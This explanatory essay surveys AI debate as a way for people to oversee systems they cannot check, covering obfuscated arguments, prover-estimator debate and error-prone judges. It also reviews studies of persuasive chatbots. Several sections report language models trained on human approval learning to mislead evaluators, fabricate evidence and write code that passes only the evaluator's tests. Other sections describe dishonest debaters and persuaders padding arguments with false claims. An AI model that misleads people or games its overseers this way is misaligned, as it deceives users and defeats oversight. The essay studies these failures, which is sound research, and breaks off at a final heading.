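In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between persuaders brings out the truth. In their model, interested parties can hide facts but cannot fake them. A decision-maker who is suspicious enough, and who knows what a party wants and what it has information about, may not need a second advocate, because she can draw the right conclusion from what the first one leaves out. If she is trusting, competition does not generally bring out the truth, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

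Yudkowsky's coin example shows why. A trusting listener who hears only from an advocate for heads sees only the three heads and puts the chance of a heads bias at 89%. If an advocate for tails then shows her the other seven flips, she reaches the correct 6% without asking what either advocate left out.

"Sufficiently opposed" means roughly that whenever the listener is about to settle on a wrong conclusion, at least one party would rather she knew everything and can show her. Two companies that sell rival brands of glyphosate may argue over which works better, but neither gains by reporting that glyphosate is harmful, while a company that sells a different weed killer would. The condition also holds when the listener wants what is best for the parties as a group, since any worse decision gives at least one of them a reason to speak up.

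Both sides also need access to the facts. If the advocate for tails can look at only a few flips and finds one tail, the trusting listener sees three heads and one tail, and puts the probability of a heads bias at 80%. A plaintiff who cannot pay for an expert is in the same position in court.

The assumption that nobody can fake a fact is less likely to hold when the dispute is over an argument. A listener can see that a coin landed heads, but may not be able to tell whether a step in a toxicologist's reasoning is sound. If she cannot, hearing a second toxicologist contradict the first may not help her judge the argument.

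### How AI debate works

AI debate tries to narrow a disagreement until a judge can settle it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot assess. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the system that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning.

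In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska, her original answer.

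A debate covers only one path through the possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence of how good the moves were.

Counting primes illustrates the narrowing. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and her two figures must add up to 78,500. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, a single number remains, and Alice has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge only has to check her addition and test whether that one number is prime, which is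 easy. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim is plausible because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to expose only one false part.

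"AI Safety via Debate" uses an analogy from the theory of computation to support having two AI advisers argue against each other before a judge. In the analogy, the judge is a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer questions it can solve within that time. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudokus. Each further round of reply and counter-reply adds harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, two advisers who play perfectly let the program answer every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number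 of moves.

Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy and that they don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could find Alice's false half because he knew how many primes each half contained. If the range ran up to a 600-digit number, no real system could count the primes.

The rules differ from a court's in ways that should favor true answers. Nobody assigns Alice or Bob a side, so both may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one. A debater can also win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent made many other points. That rule suits a chain of reasoning but not a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where exposing one weak piece proves little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that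 an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

A debater who can change the story between turns can lie more easily. In Irving and colleagues' toy version, with an image classifier as the judge, the honest side won 89% of games when the liar had to name a false answer in advance and 74% when it did not. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found the same weakness when people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' remedy for AI systems is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy can't tailor its answer to the later turns because it has no access to them.

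### The flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses of this kind but could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know must contain a flaw, although neither can say where it is.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements is false, but can't say which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. Splitting the ranges further, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help.

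Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, so a failure to find a flaw means little. They worry more about the physics debates, where an expert might distrust an argument only because solving many problems has given him a feeling for which approaches go wrong. He can't pass that experience on to a layperson during a debate.

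They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues

A, and if A then F, therefore F

Exactly one of Alice's two premises is false. If A is true, the second premise is false, because it leads from something true to something false. If A is false, the first premise is false. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which one it is. Alice can then defend each premise in the same way, using a new uncertain statement, so that she has four premises and exactly one is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 premises, each with about one chance in a thousand of being the false one.

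If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the error 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, she sees 20 correct steps, as she would with a sound argument. Passing this check multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so a claim that started with a 50% probability rises to 50.5%. She would have to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance of finding the error.

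In the prime-counting debate, Bob made up for the judge's limited time by telling her where to look. Here he can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them is wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. So the judge will reject long arguments that are correct if she accepts this complaint, and accept obfuscated ones if she dismisses it.

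Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it if it were wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. If a 1,000-step argument could fail only through 100 wrong steps, checking 20 steps at random would catch a failed argument 88% of the time, and passing would multiply the odds that the argument holds by about 8. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that short or robust. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step.

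### Estimating where the flaw might be

One way to escape the problem is to require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own computation is short.

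Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters skip most of it by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
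3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the main claim than the one he gave, Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she named its direction correctly, and loses as much if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the person's answer.

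The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies early and Alice stays honest, she recovers her losses when his estimates are finally checked against the truth.

A simplified one-round version shows how this handles the obfuscated argument. Bob says that one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong and that each has a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice must pick a step and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If she picks at random and says "too low", she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains a tenth of a percentage point each time, for a total of 99.9 points. The one time she picks the flawed step, she loses 99.9 points. On average she gains nothing, even though neither of them has found the error.

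Now suppose all 1,000 steps are correct, and Bob dishonestly says the same thing. Alice gains a tenth of a point every time. Her true argument earns only slightly more than the false one did, which is too small a difference to train on reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition, which limits how much small doubts about the parts can affect the whole:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

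A low ρ means the argument is stable. For the 1,000-step chain, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. Suppose that 400 out of 600 do. To deny the claim outright, Bob has to say that 100 of the 400 are wrong, so he has to give each a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes ρ 4. If the studies are sound, Alice can pick any of them and gain 25 points.

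Without stability, honest provers may lose, but dishonest ones still can't win on average. The rules therefore protect the judge from false claims but make debate less useful. This only partly solves Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling an obfuscated argument from a sound one that looks the same, because Alice does badly with either when both are unstable. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use estimates for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

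The theorem also requires an honest Alice to be able to answer every smaller claim that her argument could lead to. She must split claims into few parts at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has during a real debate. Training would have to find him some other way. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can't apply it to a particular debate.

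The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was also wrong. It defined stability in terms of the conditional probabilities of the parts, and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. The correction kept the main idea, but anyone who relied on the first version would have trusted a long argument with a flaw that its authors had missed.

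### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits (yes-or-no digits) of a debate a judge must read. In their basic method, Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. If the computation has a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named and three more to check it, for a total of 23. For a trillion steps, the total is only 43, because doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

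They prove that something similar holds for every problem debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. They also show that judges can't read far fewer. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and a judge who chooses at random what to read must read at least 17.

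This leaves the judge very little work, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. In the 1,000-step example, Bob needs only ten bits to name the wrong step, but he doesn't know which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, who would always know which step is wrong, and leave open whether the result holds for weaker ones.

In prover-estimator debate, a person makes one small judgment at the end of each debate, but training takes many debates. The number needed before the systems learn anything useful from the rewards grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4, and 1,000 if ρ is 10. An unstable argument therefore takes more human time as well as more computing power.

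### Judges who make mistakes

All these proofs depend on the judge getting the last small step right, so strictly none of their guarantees covers a judge who errs. The 2018 and 2026 results model the judge as a program that carries out its check exactly. Prover-estimator debate treats human judgment as the standard of truth. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that earlier formal work on debate did the same.

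The guarantees for debate can be extended to a judge whose errors are random, because repetition removes those errors. If people rule correctly on 90% of final steps and their mistakes are independent, the majority of nine people will be right 99.9% of the time. But if a step touches on a popular misconception and only 40% of people get it right, the majority of nine will be right just 27% of the time, and adding more people will lower that figure further.

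Debaters who are trying to win will look for steps that the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose Alice gives a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and most people wrongly reject ten of them. A typical judge is right about 99% of the steps, but a dishonest Bob who knows the misconceptions can direct every debate to one of the ten and win. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

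Irving and colleagues see this danger in belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Besides majority votes, they suggest choosing better judges, training them, and finding out which questions people can't judge well enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem for prover-estimator debate.

Zhang and colleagues model one person questioning one AI system, and they allow for the person's mistakes. They can limit the chance of accepting a false claim whatever the system says, but only if someone can set upper limits on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Adding checks also makes the person more likely to reject a true claim. If the person handles each check correctly 98% of the time, and one failed check is enough to reject a claim, a true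 claim passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time.

Juries may offer some protection against dishonest debaters if their members don't share the same misconceptions, such as a mistake they all learned from the same textbook. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental record of debate as mixed. It cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

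## Whether optimizing for persuasion costs truth

AI debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Scott Alexander makes a similar but broader claim in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a Slate Star Codex essay that argues against giving up on reasoned argument in politics. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. He considers violence symmetric, because a bad person can punch as hard as a good one, and says the same of rhetoric and documentaries. American health officials can make a film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and tobacco companies can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. If the film-makers are equally good, Alexander expects both films to convince people equally well whatever the facts, so a side that relies on symmetric weapons wins only by luck.

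In the pass-rate model, argument is asymmetric if judges accept arguments for true claims more often than arguments for false ones. The difference need not be large. Alexander describes truth as "a weak signal" that each mind detects a little better than chance, and he hopes that many trustworthy people can combine their judgments. If 1,001 people independently judge a question, each with a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a persuader lowered each person's chance to 48%, the majority would be right only about 10% of the time.

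Alexander claims this advantage only for "ideal conditions", which he admits may never occur. They require two people who both want the conversation, keep to the subject and accept that they might be the one who changes their mind. A chatbot told to argue for one conclusion doesn't meet the last condition. In a later post, excerpted by Play Podcasts, he also asks whether the advantage sometimes goes to the wrong side. A possible example is the argument for skipping most of the steps in preparing bitter manioc.

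Researchers have tested persuaders who face no opponent, and a persuader can succeed in these tests for different reasons. False claims may work as well as true ones. Whatever makes the persuader more convincing may also make it less accurate. Or it may tell people true things they didn't know. All three can happen in a single conversation with one chatbot.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether what they considered ordinary training made models less truthful. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, small by the standards of commercial chatbots. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

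The researchers then trained both models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that people usually run a few simple tests.

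People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments, but still accepted many more wrong outputs from after the training than from before it.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
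|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first setup, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

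The trained question-answering model still fabricated evidence, but the fabricated evidence was more convincing and the model contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read. One passed all four tests its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models did become more accurate, and people's acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the reward for looking right caused most of the harm.

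### What the reward could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they had planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code. The reward models for the question task never received the passage that the question was about, so they could not have recognized a correct answer. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough to determine the answer, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

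They reran the setup that used general chat preferences, but gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, however, so the original result also depended on the older model or how the researchers had prompted it.

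Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with little time can't check long articles either, and that many developers truncate texts during training. The first point is reasonable, since raters often approve answers they can't verify. But it is a poor defense of a paper that claimed to study standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, never mentioned these choices.

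The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that setup or repeat any of the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice. The programming result is more reliable. Its prompts were also cut short in about a third of cases, but the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

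The same training could also make a model both more accurate and more misleading. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 72%, as in the rerun. Suppose also that evaluators accept 75% of its right answers both before and after training, but that the share of its wrong answers they accept rises from 41% to 65%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then falls from 35% to 25%. But the evaluators' checking has become almost useless, because only 28% would be wrong if they accepted every answer. People who use such a model are better off until someone asks it to defend a false answer. They would then have to rely on their own checking, which training has made much less effective.

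### How chatbots beat champion debaters

In the Wen experiments, small models tried to convince people who had only a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much more capable models against people with proven skill at persuasion. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

In the first three experiments, listeners used a hundred-point scale to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy that a lay voter might hold. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. They told the models to supply information,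 the most persuasive strategy in their 2025 experiments.

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to do well. The 87 laypeople were the best of 1,154 who competed in a four-round tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best performer won £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm.

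| Persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which may have been chance.

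Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI had therefore won by fitting far more into the conversation, not by choosing better words than a champion would.

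### Claims that work whether or not they are true

Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. In a linear fit, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in how much they moved listeners (R² = 0.89). The average number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If listeners had given weight only to accurate claims, one would expect the count of accurate claims to predict persuasion better than the count of all claims.

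With only 13 averages, the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is suggestive at most, especially since persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too. The number of claims isn't the whole explanation either. The 54% increase after coaching was only 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters made just four or five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12.

The listeners' own reports are better evidence that truth made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these suspicions and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so listeners could have learned almost nothing about the AI's accuracy from how honest it seemed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned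 a lot, and about as strongly with their change of opinion.

Listeners had little chance to do better, because they faced 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, while also reading the messages and replying. Even someone who could correctly look up any one of those claims would have had to accept or reject most of them based on how plausible they seemed.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim could add a little weight, a longer list could be more likely to include one that a given listener cares about, or people could take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last would be a sensible shortcut if claims for a weak case were hard to find, but not when the persuader can make them up instantly.

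These results concern the facts offered in support of a position, not whether the position was right. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the kind of human persuader. These figures can't be divided into a rate for true claims and a rate for false ones, because the positions were matters of policy with no established right answer and every persuader argued for the same side. The experiments show that listeners were bad at noticing false facts, which would weaken any advantage of truth, but they don't measure that advantage directly.

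### What remains after some months

The chatbots affected people's donations as well as their opinions. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. An AI that explained what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another pound and detected no effect from either.

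The changes in opinion also faded. Among the 2,782 listeners who rated the positions again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is consistent with no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month, so most of the change seems to wear off within a year.

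This makes a single conversation much less alarming than it appears from the immediate figures. It is less reassuring if people talk to the same chatbot every week, or if a campaign reaches them the day before they vote. Forgetting also makes people's beliefs more accurate only if they lose false beliefs faster than true ones. Someone who hears an accurate correction and an invented statistic in the same conversation may forget both.

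### When more persuasion means less accuracy

The 2026 experiments show that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, but they do not show that persuaders have to give up truth. The 2025 experiments provide better evidence on that question. In them, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

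The researchers could then see what happened to accuracy when they changed a model in ways that might make it more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
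| Training on the most persuasive earlier dialogues | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

The first row is the clearest case of persuasion reducing accuracy, because the researchers selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion. Accuracy fell slightly, by about one claim in 45. It fell far more in the second row, but OpenAI made many changes between those two versions, so it is hard to say that greater persuasiveness caused the drop, or that OpenAI was aiming at persuasion at all.

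Telling models to supply facts similarly made their claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction. It also made about 25 claims per conversation instead of roughly ten. Accurate claims therefore rose from about eight to 15 or 16, and inaccurate ones from about two to nine or ten, so roughly half of the additional claims were wrong. A model asked for facts seems to start with its most reliable ones and then add weaker ones.

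This suggests that falsehood is a by-product of searching for more to say. The last row of the table also supports this, because a model told to fabricate became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which could hardly have affected opinions much. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, when they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

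If false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, a persuader gains nothing by replacing a true claim with a false one, but it does gain by adding false claims after it runs out of true ones. Accuracy then falls because false claims are easy to produce. A developer could remove much of the incentive to make them, for example by penalizing every claim that fails a check. The model would become less persuasive to the extent that it had fewer claims left.

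Persuasion and accuracy can also improve together. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A model that has learned more facts has more of them to use in its arguments. Whether persuasion conflicts with truth therefore depends on how a developer makes the model more persuasive. The conflict is worst when the developer rewards persuasion and nobody checks the facts.

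The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tried would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The most persuasive combination would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average one made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. It would therefore make about three times as many accurate claims as the average one and about seven times as many inaccurate claims.

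### True facts on the wrong side

Whether those listeners would end up better informed depends partly on why the persuader makes the true claims. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking. Someone who read it could learn a good deal about asbestos and still understand the effects of cigarettes less well than before. As in the coin example, a high accuracy score from a fact-checker does not show that a persuader is leading people toward the truth.

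Conspiracy theories are a better test than policy, because many of them are known to be false. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, AI has moved people both toward and away from believing them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which followed up participants after two months. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues published *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Together these studies suggest that people who believe conspiracy theories can respond to evidence, and that chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods.

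Truth can have an advantage even when a chatbot can persuade people of both true and false claims. Suppose a chatbot convinces 30% of undecided people when it argues against a false theory and 20% when it argues for it. Truth would still be favored by three to two. The ratio could change with the chatbot's instructions, because a chatbot limited to accurate claims can say less in support of a false theory.

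The experiments on debaters suggest when this would matter. Suppose there are 40 true and relevant facts in favor of a true claim, and only 12 in favor of a false one. A human persuader who can fit five facts into a conversation can defend either claim with five true facts. An AI that can fit in 37 will run out after 12 when it defends the false claim. If it can't invent anything, and if listeners respond to the number of claims, it will be more persuasive when it defends the true one. Greater speed would then restore some of the advantage Alexander hopes for.

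But if the AI may say anything, it can fill the other 25 places with invented claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners could barely tell these from true ones. The same speed then removes the advantage. They conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audiences than on the people who build and deploy it. In their experiments, accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

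A persuader could follow a strict rule against false claims and still mislead people. Anyone with enough money can fund more research and publish the results that help, which adds to the true facts supporting the wrong side. Tobacco companies, for example, did not need to invent findings about asbestos to defend cigarettes.

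## Whether judges find the truth when persuaders oppose each other

Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners heard roughly 37 claims per conversation, with no opponent to dispute them. An opponent could have pointed out the false ones, but the listeners would then have had to decide which persuader to believe. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well judges make that decision. Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single persuader argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions.

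### The first experiments

The earliest results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, which didn't help either.

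In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a text they could not see. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after talking to one human consultant. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate had no advantage when AI models did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after talking to one AI consultant. They rated the AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for how well they answered their opponents, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

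The AI debaters' lack of skill may have been the problem. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, optimized debaters for persuasiveness and found that judges became more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when they rewarded a single persuader for approval. The difference seems to be that the debaters had opponents, since a more persuasive debater is also better at exposing an opponent's false answer.

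*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

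### Why it matters what the judge can see

In the reading experiments where debate helped, the debaters had a text that the judge did not. If one sentence settled the question, a debater could quote it. In some experiments the judge could see that quotations were genuine, so the debaters could hide facts but not fake them, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, and suggest that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

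A simple formula separates the two effects. Let e be the chance that the judge gets evidence that settles the question, and g the chance of being right without it. Then

accuracy = e + (1 − e) × g

Persuasive debaters can raise e by finding evidence and lower g by making a false answer sound good. In the invented figures below, the same skill helps one judge and harms another.

| Situation | e | g | Accuracy |
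|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden, weak debaters | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Text hidden, persuasive debaters | 80% | 30% | 86% |
| Text visible, no debaters | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Text visible, persuasive debaters who find nothing the judge would have missed | 60% | 30% | 72% |

An experiment can have good reason to hide the text from judges. Readers of the glyphosate review couldn't see Monsanto's unpublished studies, and a person supervising an AI system may not have time to read everything it has read. But an experiment with a hidden text and genuine quotations provides little evidence about disputes in which both sides have the same facts and disagree about what follows from them.

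### What debate is compared with

Consultancy can also be too weak a baseline for debate. If experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right half the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge will be right 90% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy with assigned answers therefore doesn't show that a user would do better with two arguing chatbots than with one that chooses its own answer.

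A tougher test compares debate with two separate cases, one for each answer, written without any exchange between the sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using models they had trained to win. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two separate cases, and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing a case for the other side rather than from rebuttals. Judges were also equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

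### Ordinary people and unfamiliar science

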